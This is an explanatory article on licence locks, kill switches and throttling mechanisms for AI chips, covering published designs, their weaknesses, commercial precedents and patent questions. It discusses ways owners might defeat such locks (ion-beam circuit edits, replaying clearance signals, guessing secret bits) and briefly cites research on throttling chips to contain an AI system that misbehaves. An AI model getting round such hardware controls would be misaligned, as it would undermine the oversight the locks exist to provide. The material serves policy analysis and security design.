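# Licence locks and kill switches in AI chips, and the patents that could restrict them

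## What are licence locks and kill switches for AI chips?

A licence lock stops or slows an AI chip unless the chip holds a valid operating licence, a signed digital message that lets it run for a set time or a set amount of computation. A kill switch disables a working chip on command. Either would give a regulator or manufacturer some control over a chip after its sale. Since early 2024, policy researchers have worked out versions in some detail, mostly to make smuggled chips worthless and to enforce future limits on the training of very large AI models. The engineering is unfinished, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated off-switches built into hardware as still needing research and development.

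An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a chip specialised for training and running AI models. The best-known kind is the data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit). Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, and researchers began using them to train AI systems around 2010 to 2012. Training a model takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations, which thousands of chips can share. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites the example of a leading developer using more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

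AI's demand for hardware is why people consider chips a point of control. Developers need data, algorithms and computing power, and the first two are easy to copy and send abroad. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that computing power differs in four ways. Large training runs are detectable because they need big, power-hungry data centres. Chips are physical, so a government can keep them from particular users. Their output is measurable. And a handful of companies dominate key steps of their production. Controls would also apply to only a small share of chips. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that their argument weakens if developers learn to get dangerous capabilities out of much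 less hardware.

Existing export controls act mainly at the point of sale. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips through a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. The chips themselves had no safeguard against this, and a licence lock is an attempt to add one.

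### Firmware, signatures and nonces

Firmware is the low-level software, normally signed by the manufacturer, that controls a chip. It starts before any operating system or application, and the manufacturer can usually replace it with an update. A television that installs a new version of its built-in software overnight is updating its firmware.

A digital signature uses a pair of linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign messages. The public key can be published, because anyone who has it can check that a signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the message, but can't use it to forge a signature. This suits a licence lock because the chip needs only the public key. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that an attacker who cuts such a chip open finds no secret to steal.

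With secure boot, a chip checks its firmware's signature when the power comes on and does not start if the check fails. On a personal computer with this feature, start-up software modified by a virus will not load. O'Gara and colleagues treat licence locks as close relatives of secure boot. A licence lock requires the chip to have current permission as well as genuine firmware.

If a chip checked only the signature, its owner could save one genuine operating licence and reuse it every month. To prevent this, the chip generates a new nonce (a random number used once) each time and accepts only an operating licence that the issuer (the body that holds the signing key) has signed for that number. The one-time codes that banks send to customers' phones work in a similar way, since an old code can't be reused. A nonce can be long enough that it is very unlikely to repeat. Petrie puts the chance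 that a new 128-bit nonce matches an earlier one at about 10⁻²⁵, assuming 36 trillion earlier operating licences.

In attestation, the chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it runs, and a remote party checks it. Google uses this kind of technique to confirm that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, according to CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024).

### Locks, kill switches and location checks

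A chip with a licence lock stops working if it doesn't receive a message allowing it to continue, while a chip with a kill switch keeps working until it receives a message telling it to stop. A prepaid electricity meter works like a licence lock because it supplies current only while there is credit. A utility that sends a signal to cut off one household is using a kill switch.

O'Gara and colleagues, following a paper from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, divide a licence lock into an operating licence, a meter and a throttling action. The meter tracks time or work done, for instance by counting clock cycles, arithmetic operations or transfers to memory. Once the chip has used up its allowance, the throttling action shuts it down or slows it. Ansari reports that RAND's own scheme would cut an unlicensed GPU to 1% of its computing performance, so it would still run but be useless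 for serious training.

A kill switch works only if the command reaches the chip. Petrie observes that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place, behind physical shielding and without an internet connection. The owners who most want to keep a chip running have the most reason to disconnect it, and the sender can't reliably tell whether the chip shut down or never received the command. A licence lock eventually stops a disconnected chip, because the allowance runs down inside the chip and only the issuer can top it up. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle on a train that applies the brakes when the driver lets go.

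The chip does not need a live connection to comply with the rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes using a physical drive to deliver the operating licence to a chip with no network link. Many writers therefore call the approach "offline licensing".

A licence lock acts slowly, because a chip with three weeks left on its licence can run for three more weeks even if the issuer wants to stop it. Shorter licences stop chips sooner but make more work for everyone who follows the rules. A failure at the issuer's end can also prevent honest users from renewing their licences. Petrie suggests licence periods of days, to allow time to restore a broken channel, and notes that destroying every copy of the signing key would disable the chips permanently. With a kill switch, an intruder who learns to send the command can turn off chips that should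 be running. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes an enclosure that wipes a chip's secrets if somebody breaks in. For a similar reason, the enclosure's circuit is self-contained, so that nobody can trigger the wipe remotely.

The literature uses these names loosely. Petrie calls his design an off-switch, and Ansari lists it under "hardware kill switches", but it works by withholding renewal, so it is a licence lock in the sense used here. Most of the designs Ansari lists as remote disablement are also licence locks. Few published proposals rely on an incoming order to stop, almost certainly because of the delivery problem.

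Location checks do not disable a chip on their own. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes *t* seconds, the chip can be no farther away than *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Real networks are slower than light, which can only make the chip look farther away, so it is usually much closer than this limit. The check assumes that the owner cannot copy the chip's private key to another device. An authority could combine location checks with a licence lock by refusing to renew the operating licence of a chip that fails to prove where it is. But a law that requires only location checks, the central requirement of the Chip Security Act proposed in the US Congress, does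 not require a lock.

### Three kinds of licence

The word "licence" has three different meanings in this subject. An operating licence is the digital message described above, which a chip reads. An export licence is a government's permission to ship a controlled product abroad. A patent licence is a patent owner's permission to use the claimed invention.

One shipment could involve all three kinds of licence. Suppose a US company sells AI chips to a data centre in a country with a smuggling problem. The company needs an export licence before it ships them. The government might grant one on condition that each chip has a licence lock. The data centre would then need a new operating licence every few weeks. If somebody else owns a patent on that kind of lock, the chipmaker may need a patent licence to build it. In January 2024, CNAS proposed tying early operating licences to the terms of an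 export licence.

### Where the proposals came from

The immediate prompt came from the US government. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, tightened its rules on AI chips and asked for proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large models with worrying capabilities. It indicated that chips with such features might be exempt from the controls.

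Two think tanks published reports on these controls within ten days of each other. One, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed on 8 January 2024 that every high-performance data-centre AI chip have a hardened "security module". The module would block the chip unless its firmware was valid and up to date and, where rules required it, the chip had a current operating licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. CNAS compared this to the product keys that unlock commercial software. It argued that many of the necessary parts already existed in chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia, and that the hard part was protecting them from an owner with the tools and time to tamper with them. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to do this.

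RAND's paper, by Gabriel Kulp and six co-authors, followed on 18 January. Its subtitle refers to exempting items from two export-control categories, which shows how closely the paper tracked the government's request. The abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, describes two mechanisms for limiting the use of US-designed chips. One is offline licensing, and the other, the "fixed set", would restrict fast communication to a pre-authorised group of chips so that nobody could join many small groups into one large training cluster.

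Sastry and colleagues were more doubtful, calling remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" in February 2024, as Ansari reports. That April, Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) offered a cheaper starting point, a version of the lock that existing chips might receive as a firmware update. By December, CNAS was advising policymakers to look first to measures they could adopt immediately, such as country-level location checks, while funding research on the rest.

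The 2024 papers dealt mainly with US export controls, though CNAS was already considering international agreements. In 2025, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues went further and described chips whose rules a quorum of states could set. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a national regulator or treaty body allocating quotas of computation, with non-renewal as a "pause button" for AI development. The mechanism is much the same in each case, but the holder of the signing key differs. A state that would accept a lock run by its own regulator may well reject one run by a rival.

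### Why patents come into it

A patent is a government-granted right to exclude others from making, using, selling or importing an invention. It applies only in the country that grants it, so a US patent does not cover a chip made and used entirely in Japan, although it can cover one made in Taiwan and imported into the United States. It normally lasts twenty years from the filing date. A patent does not give its owner the right to build the invention. Someone who patents a better licence lock may still infringe an older patent on the basic lock, and must also obey all other laws about chips. The patent's claims are numbered sentences that define what it covers, and a chip infringes a claim only if it meets every requirement in that claim.

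Licence locks are exposed to patent claims because they combine familiar parts. Software companies were checking for permission over a network long before anyone proposed doing it with AI chips, and inventors have had decades to patent variations. Suppose a patent claimed a processor that generates a random number, sends it to a remote authority, checks the signature on the reply and only then enables a circuit. Today a chipmaker could avoid the claim by leaving the feature out, since no customer is demanding a chip that might stop working. A legal mandate would remove that option. Engineers could still look for a design outside the claim if the rule required only that a chip stop without current authorisation, but a rule that prescribed the random number and the signed reply would oblige every chipmaker to build exactly what the patent describes.

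## How does a lock that needs a server's permission work?

The simplest published licence lock is Petrie's 2024 firmware design, which needs no new hardware. A regulator's server signs small files, and the chip's owner loads them onto the chip. Petrie wanted the most basic design that could support US export controls, and he calls the result a "somewhat opinionated best guess". He also wanted the design to leave approved owners mostly undisturbed, be ready within a year, and make it easy to move to stronger hardware later.

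### From start-up to shutdown

Each operating licence in this design is a file containing one chip's identity number, the licence's own serial number and a number of clock cycles. A clock cycle is one tick of the internal clock that paces a chip's circuits. Petrie's example grants 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip that ticks 1.7 billion times a second would use these up in 10¹⁵ / (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 590,000 seconds, or just under a week.

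To obtain operating licences, the owner reads the identity number off each chip and sends the list to the regulator, by email or through a website. The regulator might also ask who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for. If it approves, it signs the licence files with its private key. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, which is used to check the regulator's signature. An owner can't substitute a different public key, because any change to the firmware would invalidate the manufacturer's signature on it.

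Once the chip has powered up and confirmed that its firmware is genuine, it goes through four steps:

1. It looks in its memory for a usable operating licence. The licence must name this chip, carry a higher serial number than any the chip has used before, grant a sensible allowance (a negative number would fail) and have a valid signature from the regulator.
2. If there is no such licence, the chip reports an error, asks for more and refuses to compute.
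3. If there is one, the chip records its serial number as used and then adds the allowance to a meter. The owner can now use the chip normally.
4. The meter counts down as the clock ticks. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and goes back to the first step.

Like a nonce, the rising serial numbers prevent the chip from accepting an old file again. They also let the owner load several operating licences in advance, so that the chip can move from one to the next without a pause. A chip that uses nonces can't be supplied ahead of time, because the issuer can't sign for a random number the chip hasn't generated yet. Petrie keeps the nonce as a fallback for chips that have nowhere safe to record a serial number. Such a chip would send a new request containing random data every time it started. The choice could also matter for patents, because a claim that requires a random number does not, on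 its wording, describe a chip that only compares serial numbers.

Petrie measures use in clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to time, which makes for a simple rule. A chip probably has several clocks, so it could also compare them to detect tampering. But the count doesn't show what kind of work the chip is doing, so a chip forecasting the weather uses up its allowance as fast as one training a language model. The owner also loses any unused allowance when the power goes off, since saving it would take memory that the chip can rewrite but the owner can't.

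### What the chip must already have

The design depends on three security features, all fairly common. One is firmware verification, the signature check at start-up. Without it, an owner could install firmware that contains no lock.

Firmware verification alone would not stop an owner from installing older firmware that lacks the lock, because the manufacturer signed that firmware too and the chip would accept it as genuine. Rollback protection prevents this. The chip stores the lowest firmware version it may run, and this number can go up but never down. The manufacturer can raise it in the factory on new chips. Owners of existing chips would raise it when they install the firmware with the lock, and attestation could then show the regulator that they had done so.

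The ratchet excludes only versions below its current setting. Petrie warns that if the manufacturer signs a release with a serious flaw, a chip last updated before that release could keep using the flawed version indefinitely. The manufacturer can publish a corrected version and tell owners to raise the ratchet, but an owner who wants to escape the lock has good reason to ignore the instruction.

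The chip also needs secure non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off and which the owner can't alter. This memory holds the serial number of the last operating licence and the chip's own identity number. If the owner could restore an earlier record, the chip would accept a licence it had already used. Signing the record would not prevent this, because the earlier record would also have a genuine signature. And if owners could change a chip's identity number, they could use a single operating licence to run thousands of chips.

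Ordinary flash memory is too easy to rewrite. Petrie suggests eFuses, tiny links that a chip can burn but never restore. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare links. If each operating licence burns one, a chip with 100 spare links and a working life of five years can use one licence about every 18 days. Each restart uses up another link, because the chip loses its remaining allowance. A larger allowance per licence would make the links last longer, but a restart would waste more and the issuer would have to wait longer for a chip to stop.

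### The H100 and the one-year estimate

Chipmakers publish little about the security of their AI chips, so for Nvidia's H100, Petrie relied on a product brief from March 2024. It describes a separate security device that checks the GPU's firmware before letting it start and provides rollback protection. Rollback protection needs secure memory to hold the minimum version number, so Petrie infers that the H100 has all three features. He could not find out how much of that memory is free. If there is no room to record used operating licences, the H100 would need the fallback and have to make a new request at each start-up.

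He allows three months for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version. In the best case, new and existing chips would have the lock within 12 months, and more secure hardware would follow in two to four years. He expects the work to be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because those had to recognise a particular kind of computation, while a licence lock only has to keep a count and stop the chip. But he made the estimate without access to the chips' internal designs, so it is best read as a guess at how long the engineering would take once a manufacturer had decided to do it.

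Petrie accepts that a lock in firmware is open to physical attack, but argues that it could fail on a few chips and still make smuggling unprofitable. An attack that takes expensive equipment and delicate work on every chip is of limited use to a smuggler with thousands of them. This holds only if the attack stays this difficult and expensive after somebody has worked it out. Technical feasibility also depends on the opponent. In April 2026, Ansari rated remote licensing as near-term where it builds on secure hardware already on the market, but as needing research and development where it has to resist a state with physical access to the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers firmware locks on current chips "very unlikely to be secure against state actors". It suggests adding security cameras or other means of revealing tampering, which would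 require access to the building.

### What the law would have to supply

Someone must have the authority to grant or refuse the signature that the firmware checks. Petrie does not name a regulator, but he argues against letting chipmakers decide, because they might approve a doubtful customer to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal. They could still distribute approved operating licences through the servers they already run. Petrie favours starting with firmware partly because the same legal framework would work for a later lock built into hardware.

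The harder legal problem is getting the lock onto chips that people already own. A manufacturer can load it onto new chips, but the owner of an old one can decline an update. Petrie prefers a regulation that compels owners to install it, if the government has the power to issue one. Otherwise, the United States could make the update a condition of keeping the "presumption of approval" that some buyers have under its export rules, or manufacturers could make warranties depend on it.

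Those incentives work on companies that want to buy more chips openly. They do little about chips that have already been smuggled, because the owners of those chips do not expect an export licence or a warranty repair. A firmware lock would therefore mainly affect chips that leave the factory with it and chips whose owners cooperate. Petrie also wants unannounced inspections for missing or altered chips, and reviewers who are independent of the chipmakers, because chipmakers' priorities include keeping costs low and not disturbing customers.

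### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

Without an operating licence, Petrie's chip does no computation, while RAND's would keep 1% of its performance. The H100 already has counters that record its arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power consumption. Ansari reports that RAND suggested adding circuitry to set a maximum based on the operating licence. Ansari considers this the cheapest way to build a meter and the weakest against a hostile owner. Nvidia designed the existing counters for debugging, and firmware can access them.

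An unlicensed chip slowed to 1% of its normal speed is nearly as useless to a smuggler as one that has stopped. The 2,400 chips in the Malaysian smuggling case would do the work of 24 licensed chips, and a training run that normally takes them a month would take more than eight years.

For a legitimate owner whose licence renewal hasn't arrived, a slowed chip is a little better than a halted one, because engineers can still run tests or copy data off it. Petrie's halted chip can still report the problem and accept a new operating licence. But a business that needs the full output of its chips can't operate with them running at 1%. Cutting performance only by half would spare the business much of the damage, but a smuggler could then make up the loss with just twice as many chips.

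*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally for slowing chips, because a full shutdown interrupts harmless work on the same chip and creates a single point of failure. It proposes restricting parts of the GPU's memory system, chiefly the L2 cache, a fast store that the chip's cores share. The effect depends on the task, and a language model strains the chip differently when processing a user's prompt than when generating the answer. In a simulation of Nvidia's A100, cutting the L2 cache to an eighth of its capacity reduced performance on the prompt by 71% or 80%, depending on the method, and had almost no effect on generating the answer. Making the cache eight times slower to respond mainly affected generating the answer, where performance fell by 80%. The simulated chip settled at its new speed within 5,000 to 80,000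 clock cycles, a small fraction of a millisecond.

These results have limited bearing on export control. Ma and colleagues are mainly concerned with an AI system that misbehaves on a chip its owner is entitled to use. In that case nobody yet knows how serious the threat is, so a graded response makes sense. A chip that loses 80% of its performance still does a fifth of its normal work, so five smuggled chips slowed this way would match one at full speed. The experiments also tested only models answering users, not training. If an owner shouldn't have the chip at all, RAND's 1% or a complete stop would work better.

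### When the issuer or its key fails

A licence lock depends on the issuer keeping its private key secret, because anyone who steals the key can produce operating licences that chips will accept. With a firmware lock, the manufacturer can respond by releasing firmware that contains a new public key and raising the ratchet. But chips running on forged licences are the least likely to receive the update. The manufacturer's signing key is just as sensitive, because a thief could use it to sign firmware without a lock. Petrie notes that a dishonest employee could do the same damage.

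One defence is to require several signatures. Petrie suggests that two-thirds of the approved regulators might have to sign, while Petrie and colleagues consider requiring signatures from all, or a majority, of a set of governments. If an operating licence needs *k* signatures out of *n*, a thief must steal *k* keys, but renewal fails for everyone if *n* − *k* + 1 signatories are absent or unwilling. With nine regulators and a two-thirds rule, a thief needs six keys and four regulators can block renewal. If all nine must sign, any one of them can block it.

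The difference is large even if nobody acts in bad faith. Suppose each of the nine regulators' systems is down 1% of the time, independently of the others. Requiring all nine signatures would leave owners unable to renew about 8.6% of the time, compared with roughly one time in a million under the two-thirds rule. Real failures would be less independent, since the regulators might share software or be attacked together.

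Governments would also have to agree on who holds the keys, and Ansari finds that nobody has designed a shared arrangement in detail. One open question is what happens when a signatory does not respond.

Owners can keep their chips running through a short outage if the chips hold spare operating licences. A four-week reserve covers a four-week outage, but it also gives four more weeks of computing to an owner whose approval the regulator has just withdrawn. For this reason, Petrie treats hoarding as a form of attack and suggests that regulators require attested proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. That would limit the reserve, but the regulator would still have to decide how long an outage honest owners should be able to survive.

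### Locks already on sale

Companies have sold hardware and software that work in similar ways. For example, Intel On Demand let customers pay to switch on extra features whose circuits were already built into some Xeon server processors. The customer loaded a certificate containing a key, then an activation file. The processor used the key to check the file, and the feature became available after a full restart.

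The product had most of the parts that Petrie's design needs. According to Intel (2022), each processor has a protected inventory number, a counter of powered-on time that only goes up, and a separate counter for each paid feature. Processors with attestation enabled could prove to a remote party which features were activated and what their meters read. Products like this may also count as prior art against later patents. Ansari reports that RAND noted the product's resemblance to RAND's own scheme.

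Intel appears to have dropped On Demand. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel archived the supporting software in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website. According to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*, the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon had On Demand, but the current Xeon 6 does not. Both outlets drew on a report by the technology site Phoronix and inferred from these signs that the programme had ended; Intel had not announced it. Customers had complained about paying again for circuits inside a processor they had already bought.

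Nvidia's virtual-GPU software lets several virtual machines, which are simulated computers running as software on a real one, share a physical GPU. Each virtual machine obtains a software licence from a licence server. Customers can use a server hosted in the cloud or run one on their own premises with no connection to Nvidia's licensing portal. To license a local server's virtual machines, an administrator downloads licences from the portal and uploads them to the server by hand, much as an owner would supply operating licences to a disconnected chip. Nvidia also provides a high-availability setup for local servers, so that a fault does not cut customers off.

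The driver, the software through which a virtual machine uses the GPU, enforces the licence. A virtual machine without a valid licence keeps running, but with reduced performance. The lock applies to Nvidia's virtualisation software, not to the chip itself, so someone who runs the GPU directly with an ordinary driver does not need one of these licences. Other restrictions are only contractual. In its software agreement, Nvidia (2026) has customers acknowledge that pre-release versions are not intended for business-critical systems, but a licence server could not detect such use.

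The two products settle some practical doubts about licence locks. On Demand showed that a mass-produced processor can verify permission for a particular circuit and keep a running count of its use. Nvidia's system shows that data centres can routinely manage renewable licences, even without an outside connection. Neither product disables a whole chip, though. A Xeon without any paid features still works as a server processor, whereas an AI chip is supposed to be nearly worthless once its operating licence runs out.

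They are also weak evidence that a lock would withstand a determined attacker. CNAS cautions that commercial versions of these mechanisms are not usually built to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. A company that cheated Intel would have saved a fee, but risked a lawsuit and its relationship with a major supplier. A smuggler who defeats a licence lock has already broken the law to get the chips, and gains a data centre that no legal seller would supply. Even if nobody had ever broken On Demand's lock, that would have been little proof of its security, because few of its customers had much to gain from an attack.

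## Can the lock be built into the silicon itself?

A firmware lock has a single point of failure, because one piece of software decides whether the whole chip runs. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie proposes building the check into the circuits that do the computing and repeating it thousands of times. An attacker would have to alter those circuits one by one, on every chip, without damaging the working parts around them. The lock looks buildable because its components are small and mostly familiar, though so far Petrie has published only a design, without a prototype. It is less clear that the lock would withstand an attack by a government.

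### Thousands of small locks

The repeated circuit is a security block. It checks for authorisation and, if there is none, disables a piece of logic that the chip needs. Petrie's simplest example is a switch that sends data left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. Other blocks could add numbers. When a block stops, the rest of the chip still has power, but any calculation that depends on the stopped part goes wrong.

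Each block has its own usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. A valid operating licence raises the allowance by a set amount, and each operation the block performs lowers it by one. At zero, the block halts its logic until a new licence arrives.

Unplugging a chip wipes its allowance, as it does with the firmware lock. But here spare operating licences can't restart the chip, because each one is tied to a nonce that the block no longer holds. The allowance counts operations instead of hours, so it lasts longer on a lightly used chip. It also runs out first in the busiest blocks, so the owner has to renew before the busiest one stops, even if the others have allowance left.

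Most of a block's circuitry checks signatures. Petrie uses ECDSA, a common signature scheme that engineers have fitted into about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 36,000 transistors. The random-number generator can be a ring oscillator, a loop of gates whose small timing irregularities supply random digits, and one published version needs only 70 transistors. Petrie rounds the whole block up to 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, compared with the 80 billion in an H100, and would take up about 0.5% of the chip's area.

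Petrie hardwires the issuer's public key into the block, so nobody, including the issuer, can change it after manufacture. If somebody stole the signing key, no update could repair the damage. Petrie limits the harm by giving each batch of chips a different key, so that one theft would unlock only one batch.

### One renewal

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips with 1,000 security blocks each. Before the allowances run out, every block generates and stores a 128-bit nonce. A small controller elsewhere on each chip gathers the nonces, and the data centre sends them to the issuer. If the issuer approves, it signs one operating licence for each nonce. The licences go back to the controllers, which pass each one to the right block. If the block verifies that the signature is genuine and that the licence is for its stored nonce, it adds the new allowance to whatever is left of the old one.

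Only the block has to be secure. A hacked controller could lose a licence or deliver it to the wrong block, which would stop the chip, but it couldn't forge one. Under Petrie's assumptions, the chance that an old licence fits a new nonce is about 10⁻²⁶. He gives 10⁻²⁵ because his count of earlier licences is ten times too high. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each, using two licences per block per day for five years, would use 3.65 trillion licences.

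The outgoing data is a more practical worry. Petrie estimates about 10 kB per chip, so a data centre with 10,000 chips would send about 100 MB at each renewal. The amount grows with the number of blocks, because each block sends a 128-bit (16-byte) nonce. A chip with 1,000 blocks would send 16 kB. With 10,000 blocks, each chip would send 160 kB and the whole data centre 1.6 GB.

An ordinary internet connection can easily carry this traffic. But some operators keep their most sensitive data centres off outside networks, and Petrie acknowledges that they may fear leaks. Random data looks the same as encrypted data, so an inspector watching the traffic couldn't tell whether a chip was also sending out secrets. At 100 MB a day, the nonces would add up to 36.5 GB a year, enough to hold a great deal of source code.

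Petrie also sketches a block with no random-number generator, which might ease this problem. The block makes each nonce from its own identity number and a count of the licences it has used. It stores the count in antifuses, which work like eFuses except that the chip permanently closes a link instead of burning one. Daily renewals would use 1,825 links in five years, so 2,000 would be enough. The operator could predict these nonces and check that the chips were sending nothing else. But the block needs an external high-voltage supply to write to the antifuses. An attacker who cut that supply might stop the count from rising and reuse an old licence.

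### Why many blocks are harder to defeat than one

The most direct attack is to rewire the chip with a focused ion beam machine, which fires charged atoms at a chip to cut or add connections. Chip designers use these machines to test repairs. Yonatan Cale, who writes about AI security on the forum LessWrong, asked there what such an edit would cost. A commenter called Jonathan_H, whom Cale describes as being from TemperSec, thought it would be less than $1,000 (*All of Yonatan Cale's Comments + Replies*). He estimated that a machine rents for $100 to $350 an hour and that one edit takes under an hour, plus about a day of preparation for a single chip.

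At those prices, a lock with only one security block is cheap to remove. If each edit took the full hour, one edit on each of 10,000 chips would cost $1 million to $3.5 million in machine time. With 1,000 blocks per chip and one edit per block, the cost would be $1 billion to $3.5 billion. The work would take ten million machine-hours, or about 14 months for a thousand machines running continuously. Petrie mainly has in mind a secret private project with $1 billion to spend, trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. A lock with 1,000 blocks might use up that whole budget. These figures come from a rough, informal estimate, and an attacker who automated the edits could do much better.

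The risk of failure also grows with the number of edits. If each edit has a 99.9% chance of success and a failure ruins the chip, about 37% of chips survive 1,000 edits (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37) and about one in 22,000 survives 10,000. Petrie wants to place the transistors that do the checking right beside those that do useful work, so that a slip of the beam is more likely to break something the attacker needs. Designers would also have to ensure that every route through the chip passes through several blocks. Otherwise an attacker could write software that uses only the unguarded routes, without editing the hardware.

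Petrie relies partly on the fineness of modern circuits, whose features are smaller than most gallium-based ion beams can resolve. But according to a commenter, Jonathan_H, gallium beams can make edits down to about 7 nanometres, and helium beams, at three to five times the cost, down to 1 or 2. He would attack from the back of the silicon, where almost no chip has wiring or protection in the way. This may become harder within two to six years if chipmakers move power lines to the back. If he is right, small features won't protect a lock for long, and the number of edits an attacker needs to make matters more. Another commenter, Vladimir_Nesov, thought that modifying 10,000 chips this way would be completely infeasible, but said he was arguing from general principle, not specific knowledge.

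Having many blocks does not help if they share a weakness. A design mistake would let an attacker defeat them all the same way, and so would a break in the signature scheme, which a future quantum computer might achieve. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several kinds of block on each chip. Some would use other signature schemes. Others would share a secret key with the issuer, which resists quantum attack better but leaves a secret on the chip that somebody could extract. He would give every block a different key, so that unlocking one would not unlock the rest.

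One kind of block uses no cryptography. The block and the issuer share 10,000 secret bits (ones and zeros), and each operating licence must contain the 50 bits that the block requests. After 100 monthly licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the secret and would typically have to guess 25 bits. That leaves 2²⁵, or about 34 million, combinations, which Petrie equates to a year of guessing at one per second. Guessing is faster if the attacker can restart the block to get a new request for every guess, because some requests will be mostly for bits the attacker knows. The average chance of success is then (3/4)⁵⁰, so a correct guess takes about 1.8 million attempts, or three weeks at one per second. A simple block can therefore easily be weaker than it looks, although longer delays or more secret bits would restore the security margin in this case.

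### The toll-unit comment

The idea of scattering locks across a chip appeared on LessWrong before Petrie published his design. A commenter called robo proposed "toll units" in reply to Cale's thread *Some hard problems with anti tampering and their relevance for GPU off-switches*. Nvidia would give its GPUs away and charge for using them, and each GPU would regularly contact the company to buy permission for another 10¹⁵ or so arithmetic operations. Robo suggested that AI companies might like this because they are shorter of capital than Nvidia.

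Dozens to thousands of toll units would sit on the GPU's signal lines, each with a counter. A unit lets signals pass while its counter is above zero. To refill its counter, the unit generates a secret random number, encrypts it with its own public key and sends it to Nvidia through the untrusted parts of the GPU. Only Nvidia has the matching private key needed to decrypt the number and send it back. When the unit receives the right number, it adds to its counter.

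This is very close to Petrie's security block, except in how permission is proved. Petrie's issuer signs a nonce that anyone may read, while in robo's design Nvidia proves that it can decrypt a number that nobody else can. The toll units also have individual keys, so Nvidia would need to store a private key for every unit on every GPU. The wording of a patent claim that requires the chip to verify a digital signature would not describe a toll unit.

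Cale saw no need for many units to turn a GPU off, and robo's answer explains why the nonce has to be inside the chip. If a separate chip checks the operating licence and then sends the GPU a "cleared to run" signal, an attacker can record the signal, remove the chip and replay the recording forever. The GPU can reject the recording only if something inside it can detect that the signal is old. A nonce that the GPU's own circuits generate and store makes this possible. If an outside chip supplied the nonce, the attacker could replay the old nonce together with the old answer.

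Cale also suggested that the units run signed code, so that the issuer could add new restrictions later. When robo asked why an owner in an underground bunker would install such an update, Cale replied that the issuer could refuse to renew the licence until it had proof that the chip had the update. That would work, but it would make each unit a small computer with its own updates and bugs, which is much harder to inspect than a fixed circuit of 9,000 gates.

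The date of robo's comment matters because a public forum post may count as a publication, and so as prior art against a patent with a later priority date. LessWrong's list of Cale's comments, which seems to run from newest to oldest, shows his replies to robo above a comment that links to a post on X. The X post's identification number, which encodes the time of posting, dates it to 31 January 2025. This suggests that robo wrote the comment around January 2025, some eight months before Petrie's paper of that September. However, Cale could have linked to the X post some time after it appeared, so anyone challenging a patent would want the comment's own timestamp or an archived copy.

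Another forum post, *Crypto-fed Computation*, describes locks inside a chip that need a steady supply of cryptographic keys and leave the chip idle, or nearly idle, when the supply stops. In one version, the manufacturer builds a fixed list of puzzles into the chip, each with a secret number as its answer. The issuer releases the numbers one at a time, and each works only once, unlocking a certain amount of computation. Because the list is fixed, the chip could do only a fixed amount of work in its life. The post's author disclaimed expertise in the field and asked readers for better schemes and similar earlier ideas.

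### Tamper detection and self-destruction

In his thread, Cale mainly criticised a different design, in which a separate processor next to the GPU checks for permission and the package destroys itself if somebody tries to remove that processor. He argued that "getting the self destruction mechanism right isn't really the hard part". The package first has to detect an attack. For example, a designer might run a wire through the box and treat a cut as a break-in. Cale invited readers to invent a few such alarms and then work out how to defeat each one.

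False alarms make this worse. If heat counts as a sign of attack, a broken air conditioner could destroy a data centre's chips. If only extreme heat counts, attackers have more freedom to experiment. Attackers could also sabotage the air conditioning to trigger the alarm. Cale imagined an executive abandoning the scheme after replacing the hardware for the fifth time. A more sensitive alarm can therefore make the system less secure, because the owner has more reason to abandon the scheme.

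Maintenance raises a similar difficulty. If nobody may open the package, a minor fault inside could mean throwing away an expensive GPU. If a technician with the right key may open it, the key might not work, because the fault could be in the part that checks it or in that part's power supply. Cale also doubted that testing would find every serious bug, and asked whether anyone would build 10,000 units relying on tests that catch 90% of the important ones. He wondered whether the mechanism would still be secure if its design leaked. The sealed enclosure in *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) is meant to be fully open source and still resist tampering by states, so it would not depend on secrecy. Cale, however, expected states to overcome such defences without much trouble if they had easy access to the GPUs.

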